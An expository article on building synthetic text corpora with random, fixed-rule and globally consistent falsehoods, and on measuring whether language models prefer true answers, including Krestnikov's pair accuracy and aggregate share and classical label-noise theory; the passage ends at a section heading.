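# Random, systematic and globally consistent falsehoods in synthetic corpora

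## How false statements are built into a corpus

A synthetic corpus is a body of text that a computer program writes to a researcher's specification. Researchers use such corpora to study how language models handle misinformation because they can insert false statements, keep a list of them, and train a model on the text without giving it the list. The program starts from facts, called the ground truth, that the experimenter knows but doesn't label in the text. A truth is recoverable if a learner can identify it from the corpus without being told which statements are true. Whether a model can do this depends on how consistent the false statements are with one another, who makes them, and how many sources do.

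Nobody can list which statements in ordinary web text are false, and *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) gives this as one reason for inventing miniature internets instead. Without such a list, a method that claims to find the truth cannot be scored. The problem is worst for methods meant for questions that people cannot answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of getting accurate answers out of a model without human labels, and scored them against the known answers to a test set. The paper concedes that real tasks beyond human ability would have no such answers. These methods therefore have to be tested on questions with known answers, in the hope that the results carry over.

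In web text, truth also correlates with style, topic and frequency, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. An encyclopedia is mostly right, but it is also formal and widely copied, so a model that had only learned to favour formal prose would appear to favour truth. A generator can give true and false statements the same style and frequency.

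A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the sum of −log P(next token | preceding text) over the corpus. A false sentence enters that sum in the same way as a true one, because the statements carry no "true/false" labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes. Any preference for the truth therefore has to come from patterns in the text or from the way the model learns.

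### The generator, step by step

The program first needs a world, meaning a set of facts that count as true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), these facts are the solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, which an algebra program verifies. The work is a single-author preprint on small models, from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and Krestnikov withdraws three of the first version's claims in the current text. Ravfogel and colleagues use a lookup table in which each of 512 subjects has one correct attribute. Other researchers invent people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts a set of fictional biographies, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and other details. One advantage of these biographies is that no fact in them follows from any other, which separates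 recall from reasoning.

A world of unconnected facts is seriously limited for studying falsehood because it has no cross-checks, which are relations between statements that must hold if all of them are true. A false birthplace, for example, contradicts only the true birthplace. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their table lacks the many dependencies found in real text, such as the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.

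The next step is to choose the sources and their truth rates. A source is an author, real or simulated, whose statements are true at some rate. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) begin every equation with a symbol for its simulated author, and each author uses the correct meaning of an operator with a set probability. Krestnikov's corpora have no named authors and set only the proportion of correct solutions. In the main ones, each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), the researchers continue training an existing model and vary the "poison ratio", the fraction of false statements, from 10% to 100%.

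The proportion of true statements matters because a model can find them by counting if they are in the majority. In the main synthetic runs of Ravfogel and colleagues, 99% of the sequences are true, and they state that "truth" in their set-up is the attribute that occurs most often with a subject. An even split between true and false statements removes this shortcut, so evenly split corpora are the ones to use for testing whether anything besides frequency favours the truth.

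The third step is to choose how to generate the false statements. An example below shows how the options differ. The program then writes the text. Joshi and colleagues' equations are bare strings of symbols; Krestnikov's templates produce worked solutions in English; Shah and Ozgur had the language model GPT-5 write 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites, from news outlets to conspiracy pages.

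The wording of false statements can accidentally distinguish them from true ones. Under one wrong rule, Krestnikov's false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones. Shorter strings tend to get more probability, and this alone biased the scores slightly toward the false solutions; an earlier draft had attributed the bias to the simplicity of the false rules. Shah and Ozgur guarded against a different cue by making the number of articles a site publishes independent of its credibility.

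Last, the program saves the answer key. Krestnikov also lists every wrong answer the generator could have produced for a problem, and a script checks that the wrong answer in the corpus is on the list. A second version of the corpus, with the contradictions removed, can be as useful as a key. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses a corpus about 2,000 fictional people, half of whom have two conflicting biographies. The clean version omits one biography from each conflicting pair, so comparing models trained on the two versions shows the effect of the conflict.

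Shah and Ozgur's work tests agents that search for answers rather than models in training, but it shows why a key is useful. They removed every question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts, so that the remaining 587 tested reading rather than memory. When they put one false article at the top of the search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

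### Three kinds of falsehood on one road

Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie on a straight road at kilometres 0, 30, 50 and 90. Each sentence in the corpus gives the distance between two of them, and there are six such distances. For any three towns, the two shorter distances must add up to the longest, which gives four consistency checks.

A random falsehood is a false statement that the program draws independently each time, so nobody can predict it from the question. One text puts B and C 27 km apart, another 14 km. The 27 km figure fails two checks, since 30 + 27 is not 50 and 27 + 40 is not 60. Only the distance from B to C appears in both sums, so a careful reader could locate the error without a key. Krestnikov's corpora contain random falsehoods in algebra, such as a solution that ends in 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15.

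A fixed-rule falsehood results from applying one wrong rule to every case. Suppose the rule adds 10 km to every distance. All four checks now fail by 10 km, because the two shorter distances have gained 20 km between them and the longest only 10. Anyone who has worked out the rule can predict the false distance to a fifth town that no text has mentioned. A reader who trusts that distances along a road add up could also recover the true distances, by finding that the checks pass when 10 km is subtracted from each one. If a question has only two possible answers, a fixed rule can only swap them, and the result is an inversion.

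A coherent alternative world is a complete set of false facts from which the program recomputes all other statements. If the program moves town C to kilometre 60, the three distances that involve C change, the other three stay true, and every check still passes. If the corpus mixes these texts with true ones, the two sets contradict each other (A to C is 50 km in one and 60 km in the other). Each set is still internally consistent, and the contradiction doesn't show which one is false.

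| Distance in km | True | Random (one distance changed) | Fixed rule (add 10) | Alternative world (C at 60) | Fixed rule (double) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| A to C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| A to D | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 180 |
| B to C | 20 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| B to D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 120 |
| C to D | 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Failed checks, out of 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

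The last column shows that the kinds of falsehood can overlap. Doubling every distance is a fixed rule as simple as adding ten, yet it passes every check, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). The doubled distances also describe an alternative world in which the towns lie at kilometres 0, 60, 100 and 180. Multiplying all distances by any one number keeps the sums consistent in this way, but adding a constant does not.

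Whether false statements pass the checks depends on which checks the corpus makes possible. If the corpus also states that the drive from B to C takes 15 minutes at 80 km/h, the true distance of 20 km fits, but the doubled distance of 40 km does not. The falsifier would then have to recompute the driving times too. Whether a false answer is predictable from the question and whether the false answers agree with one another are separate properties, but descriptions of a corpus often conflate them.

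The word "coherent" can cause confusion between systematic and globally consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov uses it for a fixed rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c in place of ab + ac. The program applies the rule consistently, but its results contradict one another. The rule turns 3(2 + 4) into 10 and 3(4 + 2) into 14, though the two expressions are equal. Results from this condition are therefore evidence about predictable falsehoods, but they do not by themselves show what happens with a false world that passes every check.

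Some constructions are harder to classify. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by swapping names globally, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The swap applies one rule everywhere and preserves many relations between the names. It can even produce a true sentence, since "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The surrounding paragraphs will still be mostly false, but a key that counted every altered sentence as false would be wrong about this one.

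*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) comes close to building an alternative world in more natural language. It further trains a model on false versions of recent news events. One dataset only instructs the model to give the false outcome and never admit that it is false. The other describes the world in which that outcome happened, including some of its consequences. This material is probably best seen as partly coherent, because it doesn't recompute everything the false outcome would change, and nobody can run every cross-check on real-world news.

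### Three senses of "recoverable"

The claim that a model trained on such a corpus recovers the truth can mean three different things, and it can be true of the same model in one sense and false in another.

The weakest claim is that the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to a false one. *Layer of Truth* defines a model's "belief" this way, as its preference between a true continuation and a plausible false one. The result depends heavily on the choice of false answers.

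A harder test is whether the model generates the true answer. In Krestnikov's experiments with random errors, models with 86 million parameters ranked the correct solution above one sampled wrong solution in 87.4% of cases but wrote the correct answer to only 52.8% of test problems. On multi-step arithmetic they never wrote it. Both results are possible because a model can rank the truth above one wrong answer while giving a different wrong answer a higher probability. Suppose the distance from B to C is 20 km, and a model gives 20 km a probability of 0.30, the random falsehood of 27 km a probability of 0.10, and 30 km a probability of 0.35. The model ranks the truth above the random falsehood but writes 30 km, the most probable answer.

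The remaining sense concerns the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, on these numbers and test whether it can distinguish true from false. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read off the true answer to an equation and another to read off the false one, just before the model answered. The probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, whether the equation came from a truthful or an untruthful simulated author. Probes for an unrelated answer never reached 50%. Both answers were present in the model's internal states, but this does not show that the model preferred the true one.

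Ravfogel and colleagues found that a probe on Llama 3 8B, a large model that Meta trained on ordinary text, separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy. Yet when they put false sentences before a question, the probability of the correct answer was less than a quarter of what it was after true sentences. The separation and the model's predictions are more closely connected in their small models trained on synthetic data, which use the distinction to predict falsehoods better. In these models, the separation appears at about the time the model learns to give the correct attribute less probability in false sequences.

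Researchers usually train probes on statements already labelled true or false. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that look for the distinction without labels, using statements that also differed in a more conspicuous way, such as political leaning or toxicity. Most of the methods found the conspicuous feature, whether or not the prompt asked about it. A high probe score therefore shows that the information is in the model, but someone without labels might still be unable to find it.

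## How to measure whether a model prefers the true answer

In the weakest sense of recovery, a model gives the true answer more probability than a false one. The score for this depends on how many false answers there are to compare with. The first version of Krestnikov's preprint did not account for this, so the current version withdraws a central claim.

### The experiments

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems of four types, each with a correct and a wrong solution. Each text consists of the problem, a few numbered steps and an answer. A random falsehood changes one step to a plausible miscalculation, while fixed-rule falsehoods apply the same wrong rule to every problem of a given type.

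In a second corpus, which Krestnikov calls "standard", each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. No problem has two conflicting answers, so the only conflict is between the methods used to solve different problems. Half of the solutions are correct unless an experiment varies the proportion.

Krestnikov trained transformer language models from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics. The models had 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In most runs, a token was a single character. Each model trained for 5,000 steps on batches of 32 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 41 million characters. The larger models got no more training than the smaller ones, so some differences between sizes may reflect how far training had progressed. Later runs used models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, which went through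 only 44% of their training text.

Two models trained on the same text can differ because they start from different random numbers. Krestnikov therefore trained four models of each size in the core conditions, each from its own random seed. The 86-million-parameter models originally had two seeds on the main corpus. A rerun with four seeds on byte-identical corpora has replaced those results. Some secondary experiments still have two seeds or one. The preprint documents more than 500 training runs.

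### Pair accuracy and its flaw

The first version scored models by pair accuracy, how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution of a problem than to one sampled wrong solution. A score of 50% looks like chance, and a score well above that looks like a preference for the truth.

Suppose a corpus answers a question correctly half the time and otherwise gives one of five wrong answers, each equally often. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer wins every pairwise comparison, so pair accuracy is 100%, yet the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one. This happens because of mass splitting, in which the probability of a wrong answer is spread over several alternatives, so the correct answer can beat each of them without being preferred overall.

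The correct answer can win in this way even when it is rare. If 10% of the answers are correct and the other 90% are spread evenly over 20 wrong ones, each wrong answer has 4.5%, so the correct answer still wins every comparison. The first version of the paper treated pair accuracy above 50% in a corpus with 90% random errors as a sign that the model still prefers the truth when most answers are wrong. Krestnikov now says such a score is not evidence of a preference.

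The underlying mistake is about the null value, the score of a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text. With one wrong answer that is as common as the truth, the null value of pair accuracy is 50%. With five equally common wrong answers, each rarer than the truth, it is 100%. Pair accuracies from corpora with different numbers of wrong answers are therefore not directly comparable. Corpora with a single wrong answer per question do not have this problem, so the results for one wrong rule, where models show no preference for the truth, did not need reinterpreting.

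Statistical significance can't distinguish a real preference for the correct answer from mass splitting. The first version reported a p-value below one in a million for several of its pair-accuracy results, but mass splitting makes the correct answer beat a sampled wrong one just as reliably as a real preference would. With thousands of pairs in a test, either will produce a tiny p-value.

### The aggregate share

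The current version relies mainly on the aggregate share, which compares the correct answer with all the false ones together. If c is the correct answer to a question and w₁, w₂, …, wₘ are all the false answers the generator can produce, then

aggregate share = P(c) / [P(c) + P(w₁) + P(w₂) + … + P(wₘ)]

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole answer, and the score for a model is the average over problems. In the example with five wrong answers, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%, so splitting the false side has no effect. In the earlier example of the road from B to C, the model gave the true distance a probability of 0.30 and two false ones 0.10 and 0.35. If those were the only false answers possible, the aggregate share would be 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%.

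The null value is exactly 50% on the main corpus because each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that has memorised both solutions gives each half the probability. A model that has learned what kinds of errors occur, but not which one the corpus contains for this problem, gives half to the correct answer and spreads the other half over the possible errors. Both models score 50%. If the corpus contained K wrong solutions for every correct one, the same argument would give a null value of 1/(K + 1), or 20% for K = 4. Krestnikov measures the share on the training problems because their frequencies are known exactly.

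With random falsehoods and 86 million parameters, pair accuracy is 87.4% and the aggregate share is 59.0%, so the correction removes about three quarters of the apparent excess over 50%. The 59.0% figure excludes problems whose solution strings match those of other problems. Including them gives 56.3% in a two-seed run.

### Two wrong rules instead of one

The multi-rule experiment shows how much the two measures can differ. It uses N wrong rules for each type of problem instead of one. A selector, the procedure that decides which false answer the corpus contains for a given problem, picks one of these rules at random. Each rule is still simple, but when N is 2 or more, the rule that applies can't be predicted from the problem.

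In the first version, pair accuracy jumped when the second rule was added and kept rising afterward. The models had 3.5 million parameters and trained on the standard kind of corpus, with four seeds for each N.

| Wrong rules (N) | Pair accuracy, first version | Probability of each false answer if a model copies frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 25% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 16.7% |
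| 5 | 84.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 5% |

Krestnikov explained the jump by compression. To store the false solutions compactly, a learner would need the N rules and a record of which rule applies to each problem. That record takes log₂ N bits per problem, or 5,000 bits for 5,000 problems and two rules. The correct solutions need no such record. On this account, models prefer the truth when the false answers take more information to describe, and the step from one rule to two was the central evidence for it. In the first version, Krestnikov called this result the most revealing one about the mechanism.

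The last column of the table, which assumes that the rules give different answers to the same problem, suggests a simpler explanation. With one wrong rule, a model that copies frequencies gives the true and false answers 50% each, so chance decides which ranks higher. With two wrong rules, each false answer gets 25% and the true answer ranks first. Adding more rules widens the margin, so small errors in the model's probabilities are less likely to reverse the ranking. Pair accuracy should therefore jump at N = 2 and then rise more slowly, whether or not the model prefers the truth.

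The aggregate share can distinguish between these explanations because it adds up the probabilities of the false answers. In the current version, going from one wrong rule to two raises pair accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the aggregate share barely changes, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule split the false side's probability between two answers without moving any of it to the true answer.

Krestnikov has withdrawn the original reading and now reports the experiment as a negative control, a case where a sound measure should find no effect. The March 2026 abstract still states that two competing wrong rules "suffice to restore" the preference for correct answers, so anyone who has read only that abstract has the wrong result. The experiment shows that a random choice between two wrong rules is not enough to make these models favour the truth, though compression may still affect what models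 learn.

### What still distorts the share

The aggregate share has its own problems. The easiest to correct is answer length, which slightly favours the false solutions under one wrong rule. A model computes a solution's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so adding a token with a probability of 0.8 lowers the solution's probability by a fifth. On the standard test set, the false solutions are 0.71 tokens shorter, a slightly wider gap than on the main corpus.

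Krestnikov corrects for this by scoring only problems whose correct and false solutions have the same length. Under one wrong rule, the share is then 49.3% to 49.9% on the standard corpus and 46.7% to 49.3% on the main one, close to the null value of 50%. Pair accuracy also moves closer to 50% when the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, allows tokens longer than one character. For the smallest models under one wrong rule, it rises from 43.5% to 49.3%. But length matching discards a lot of data. In one evaluation with random errors, it left 1,179 of 4,565 problems.

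A harder problem is that models assign some probability to wrong answers they have never seen. Krestnikov measured this leakage by training models on correct solutions only. These models should score close to 100%. At 86 million parameters they score 99.7%, but at 3.5 million they score only 64.1%.

The small models are unsure of the mathematics. A model that cannot work out a digit spreads its probability over several, and some of the resulting answers are on the generator's list of errors. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and each of 20 listed errors 0.01. Its score is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%, even though it has never read a false statement. The formula ignores the remaining 0.40, which is on strings the generator cannot produce. Language models commonly put probability outside the answers a researcher has listed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer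 Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) describes this for multiple-choice questions. Uncertainty lowers the score in Krestnikov's measure because some of the probability falls on listed errors, and there are usually many of those and only one correct string.

For small models, 50% is therefore too high a standard. As a rough calculation, if a model gave half its weight to solving problems correctly and half to making errors, and its correct half were only as accurate as the clean 3.5-million-parameter model, it would score about 32% (half of 64.1%) with no preference for falsehood. A clean model of the same size is a better guide to what a small model can score than the maximum of 100%. However, leakage is unlikely to support the original interpretation of the multi-rule experiment. It might hide a small gain when a second false answer is added,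 but hiding one as large as the 32-point rise in pair accuracy would take a remarkable coincidence.

Scores below the null value need the same caution. On the main corpus with random falsehoods, pair accuracy exceeds the aggregate share by 53.1 percentage points at 3.5 million parameters. Pair accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the share must be below 47%. In the smallest models, weak arithmetic is a more plausible cause than a preference for random errors over the truth, because a model that cannot compute the answer cannot concentrate its probability on it. Krestnikov has not established this, and in a later experiment leaves the source of the below-null scores unresolved. The preprint also lists the measure's dependence on the model's architecture as a limitation.

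Krestnikov claims that models with 86 million parameters prefer the truth to random falsehoods on both corpora, but doesn't claim this for smaller models. Among the smaller models, only a generation test distinguishes those trained on random errors from those trained on one wrong rule. In that test, the model writes solutions to 500 new problems, taking the most probable token at each step, and an algebra program checks the answers. The test doesn't require a list of possible errors, but a model's score also depends on its mathematical skill.

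Model size also distorts pair accuracy. On the main corpus, pair accuracy exceeds the aggregate share by 53.1 points at 3.5 million parameters, and this gap shrinks to 52.5, 45.1 and finally 28.4 points as models grow to 86 million. In an experiment where each solution included a check of its own result, pair accuracy fell from 70.9% in the smallest models to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter ones. The paper's first version concluded that larger models benefit less from such checks, but the shrinking gap could produce a decline like this by itself. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in that experiment and no longer interprets the trend.

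### Why natural text resists the measure

Calculating the aggregate share requires a complete list of false answers. This is feasible for short mathematical solutions built from templates, but much harder for the altered Wikipedia paragraphs, which Krestnikov made from 20,000 originals. In the random version, the program replaced each name with a random name of the same type. A paragraph with three names and 1,000 possible replacements for each has a billion false versions, too many to score.

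Pair accuracy is the only measure left, and with so many false versions its null value is close to 100%. The models scored between 69.5% and 71.5%. In the paper's first version, Krestnikov took these scores as confirmation that the preference for truth extends to real text, but now labels them uninterpretable. The pair accuracies are also only descriptive for a 490-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages with contradictory mathematics mixed in.

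Krestnikov also tried to keep the list manageable by using only paragraphs with a single name, and only types of name with few alternatives, such as nationalities and events. That still left an average of 2,764 false versions per paragraph. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored near 100%, but they scored 1.7% at the smallest size and 5.6% at the largest. A score of 5.6% against 2,764 false versions means the true version is about 164 times as probable as the average false one. The false versions outweigh it only because there are so many. Models trained on randomly altered paragraphs scored 1.6% to 4.0%, but these scores can't be used to infer their preferences, because models trained on unaltered text did hardly better.

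If every name has one fixed replacement, the list has only one false version and the measure is usable again. But names differ in length, so only 25 of the 384 test paragraphs had true and false versions of equal length. The scores on those 25 are near the null value on average, and too uncertain to support strong conclusions about any one model size.

A correct answer to an ordinary question can have several wordings, so mass splitting can also count against the truth. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which may be the same answer but divide the probability between them. A fair aggregate share would have to add up every correct wording as well as every false answer. Holtzman and colleagues instead reweight each option by how likely it is in the general context of the task, which improved accuracy on a range of multiple-choice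 datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that such corrections can be useless or even harmful for some models, so there is no standard adjustment that would extend Krestnikov's measure to free text.

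## Falsehoods drawn at random

Random falsehoods about the same fact rarely agree. If several writers independently misremember the year a bridge opened, they will probably give different years, while those who remember it correctly all give the same one. The truth can therefore be the most common answer even in a corpus where most statements are false. A language model trained on such a corpus might rank the true answer first only because it is the most common.

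### When the truth is the most common answer

Suppose each statement about a fact is true with probability p and otherwise gives one of m wrong answers, all equally likely. The true answer then makes up a fraction p of the statements, and each wrong answer a fraction (1 − p)/m. On average, the truth is the most common answer if

p > (1 − p)/m

which simplifies to p > 1/(m + 1). With 99 wrong answers, the truth rate only has to exceed 1%.

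If a corpus mentions the bridge's opening year 200 times and 20% of the mentions are true, the correct year appears about 40 times. The other 160 mentions are spread at random over 99 wrong years, an average of about 1.6 each, and the most frequent wrong year will usually have only five or six. A reader can therefore find the correct year by choosing the one mentioned most often, even though most mentions are false.

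Near the threshold, identifying the correct year by counting mentions takes much more text. At a truth rate of 2%, the correct year gets about 4 of the 200 mentions, and about five of the wrong years will get at least five by chance. With 20,000 mentions, the correct year gets about 400 and each wrong year about 198, give or take 14, so the correct year is clearly ahead again.

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent and evenly spread. If some errors are more common than others, the truth rate has to exceed the frequency of the most common wrong answer. Suppose half of the 160 false mentions give the same wrong year because their authors copied one another. That year then has 80 mentions against 40 for the truth, even though the proportion of true statements hasn't changed.

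A model that copied the frequencies in the original example would give the correct year a probability of 20%. It would always be right if it always wrote its most probable answer, but wrong four times in five if it sampled answers according to their probabilities. Such a model has no bias towards the truth, since a false year would get the same 20% if it had the 40 mentions instead. A model with a bias towards the truth would give the correct year more than 20%.

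### Two possible answers

If a question has only two possible answers, all errors fall on the same wrong one, and the threshold rises to 1/2. If the error rate is η, so that p = 1 − η, the true answer's share of mentions exceeds the false answer's by 1 − 2η. This margin is 20 percentage points at an error rate of 40% and zero at 50%, where more text cannot help identify the true answer.

A small margin also takes more text to detect. In n independent mentions, the truth's expected lead is n(1 − 2η), but chance typically shifts the lead by about √n when η is near one half. The expected lead must be several times √n to be reliable, so n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 25 at an error rate of 40%, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%.

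Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a similar result for learning rules rather than single facts. Their learner sees examples with yes-or-no labels, and chance flips each label independently with probability η. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with the flipped labels, a fraction η of them. A rule that is wrong about a fraction d of the examples disagrees with the correct labels on those examples and with the flipped labels on the rest, which gives

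d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Any rule whose error exceeds a tolerance ε therefore disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). For a fixed tolerance, the number of examples needed to detect this gap grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Learning is possible at any label error rate below 50%, and the learner doesn't have to know the rate in advance. Angluin and Laird give a procedure for estimating it, and the number of examples required grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

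A rule applies to many questions, so the learner can gather evidence for it without seeing repeated answers to any one of them. Even in Krestnikov's "standard" corpus, which has one solution per problem, a learner could find that one method of expanding brackets appears in far more solutions than any other.

The theorem shows that the data contain enough information, but not that a particular training method will extract it, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible even for simple classes of rules. The theorem also requires the error rate to be the same for every question. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two questions. One accounts for 10% of the examples and has wrong labels 60% of the time, and the other accounts for 90% and has wrong labels 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is below one half. But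 the learner chooses a rule that gets the rarer question wrong, because that rule disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 49.2%.

Random errors in the question can be worse than random errors in the answer. For example, an author might attach a correct distance to the wrong pair of towns. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier proofs that, if the error rates are unknown and differ between parts of the question, such errors can make it impossible to identify an accurate rule from any amount of data. Two different rules, each with its own pattern of errors, can then produce exactly the same data.

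### Errors chosen by an adversary

Errors chosen by an adversary can do far more damage than random ones. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that, to keep its own error below ε, a learner can tolerate an adversarial error rate of at most ε/(1 + ε). For 90% accuracy, that limit is about 9%, whereas a learner can tolerate random label errors at any rate below 50%.

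The proof constructs two rules that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose a learner is being trained to recognise edible mushrooms. The two rules agree about the common species, but of two rare species, U and W, one rule classifies only U as edible and the other only W. The learner receives 100 true examples of edible mushrooms, 90 of a common species and 10 of whichever rare species is edible. The adversary adds 10 false examples of the other rare species. The learner now has 90 examples of the common species, 10 of U and 10 of W, whichever rule is correct.

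The adversary can do the same with the poisonous mushrooms. A learner who then picks the wrong rule will misjudge 10% of the edible mushrooms, and more data in the same proportions won't help. The adversary needed only 10 errors in 110 examples, or 9.1%, because it put them all where the rules differ. Random errors at that rate would mostly have fallen elsewhere.

This adversary can replace the whole example, not only its label, so the comparison with random label errors isn't exact. Theorists treat the two kinds of error as fundamentally different. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random label errors, as long as the rate of those errors is below 50% by some fixed margin, while the rate of adversarial errors essentially sets a floor on the learner's error.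 The floor is higher if the adversary can read the whole data set before choosing which examples to corrupt. At a corruption rate of 10%, this raises the lowest error that a learner with a deterministic rule can guarantee from about 11% to 20%.

### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

These theorems concern idealised learners, but an early large test of neural networks on images found that the networks could learn despite far more random error than many researchers expected. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still recognised 91% of test digits after training with 100 random labels for every clean one.

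With ten digits to choose from, a random label is correct a tenth of the time. Out of 101 labels for images of a given digit, one clean and 100 random, about 11 were therefore correct. Each of the nine wrong digits had about 10, so the correct label was still narrowly the most common. Networks also reached over 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions over 70% of the time with 5 random labels per clean one.

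Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. They added 20 wrong or random labels per clean one and skewed them toward digits the network often confused with the right one, toward digits it rarely confused with the right one, or toward digits in a random order. In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to its level with uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. This fits the general threshold, which depends on the frequency of the most common wrong answer and not on the total amount of error.

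They propose that errors cancel during training. At each step, the training algorithm averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch by computing the average effect of the noise exactly, accuracy didn't fall as the noise increased. The noise made the average adjustment smaller but didn't change its direction.

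More noise did require more data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50. Including the random labels, the total rose 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000. The correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank from 1/11 of the labels to 1/51, and the square of that ratio is about 21. The data requirement therefore grew roughly as in the two-answer calculation, though this compares only two noise levels.

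Test accuracy depends only on which label the network ranks first, so these results do not show that neural networks prefer the truth. With 100 random labels per clean one, a network that matched the label frequencies exactly would give the correct digit a probability of only 11% and still be right every time. The paper also explicitly excludes errors chosen by an adversary.

### Language models at equal proportions

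Krestnikov's aggregate share can show a preference beyond frequency, because without one it would be 50% on both corpora. The table gives the average shares for models trained on random errors and the percentage of new problems that models solved correctly when they wrote their own answers.

| Parameters | Aggregate share, main corpus | Aggregate share, standard corpus | Correct written answers, random errors | Correct written answers, one wrong rule |
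|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The 59.0% share on the main corpus means that the 86-million-parameter models made the correct solution about 1.4 times as probable as all the listed false solutions combined. The result was consistent across the four random seeds, whose 95% confidence intervals all lie between 57.2% and 60.7%.

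The standard corpus gave almost the same result, 59.4%, with a different generator and an average of 5.5 possible false solutions per problem instead of 12. On this corpus, the effect appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more. Results from the two corpora are similar for the largest of these models but differ for those with 12 and 26 million parameters. Krestnikov considers the main corpus harder because it contains contradictions about each individual problem.

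Smaller models showed no measurable preference on the main corpus. Leakage onto false solutions they had never seen may not be enough to explain scores so far below 50%. In the calibration runs on correct solutions only, models scored 93.2% at 12 million parameters and 97.3% at 26 million, so they leaked fairly little. But those runs used a different set of problems, and models trained on contradictory solutions may also learn the arithmetic less well.

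The 59% figure might also overstate the preference, because the aggregate share counts only false solutions that the generator can produce. Suppose a model imitates the random errors imperfectly, giving 50% of its probability to the correct solution, 35% to errors the generator can produce and 15% to other wrong answers. The share is then 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.35), or 59%, with no preference for the truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that the calibration on clean text cannot exclude a bias in models trained on contradictions. The close agreement between two corpora with different lists of errors is some evidence against this explanation, since the imitation would have to be about equally imperfect on both.

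The shares in the table are for problems in the training data. In a separate set of runs, Krestnikov trained models on 500,000 texts and measured the share on about 2,500 new problems, comparing only solutions of equal length. The 86-million-parameter models scored 45.5%, so their preference on training problems did not carry over to new ones. The share first rose clearly above 50% at 418 million parameters, where it was 56.8%, and stayed between 54.5% and 56.6% in larger models, up to 3.08 billion parameters.

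These larger models also had a different design, based on Qwen3, a more recent family of language models. Models of the older design and almost the same size (413 million parameters) averaged 51.2%, with one seed at 52.3% and the other at 50.1%, so design may matter as well as size. There is no sign that the preference keeps growing with size, but the largest models had little training for their size, so the effect of more training is unclear from these runs.

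### Why correct written answers do not prove a preference

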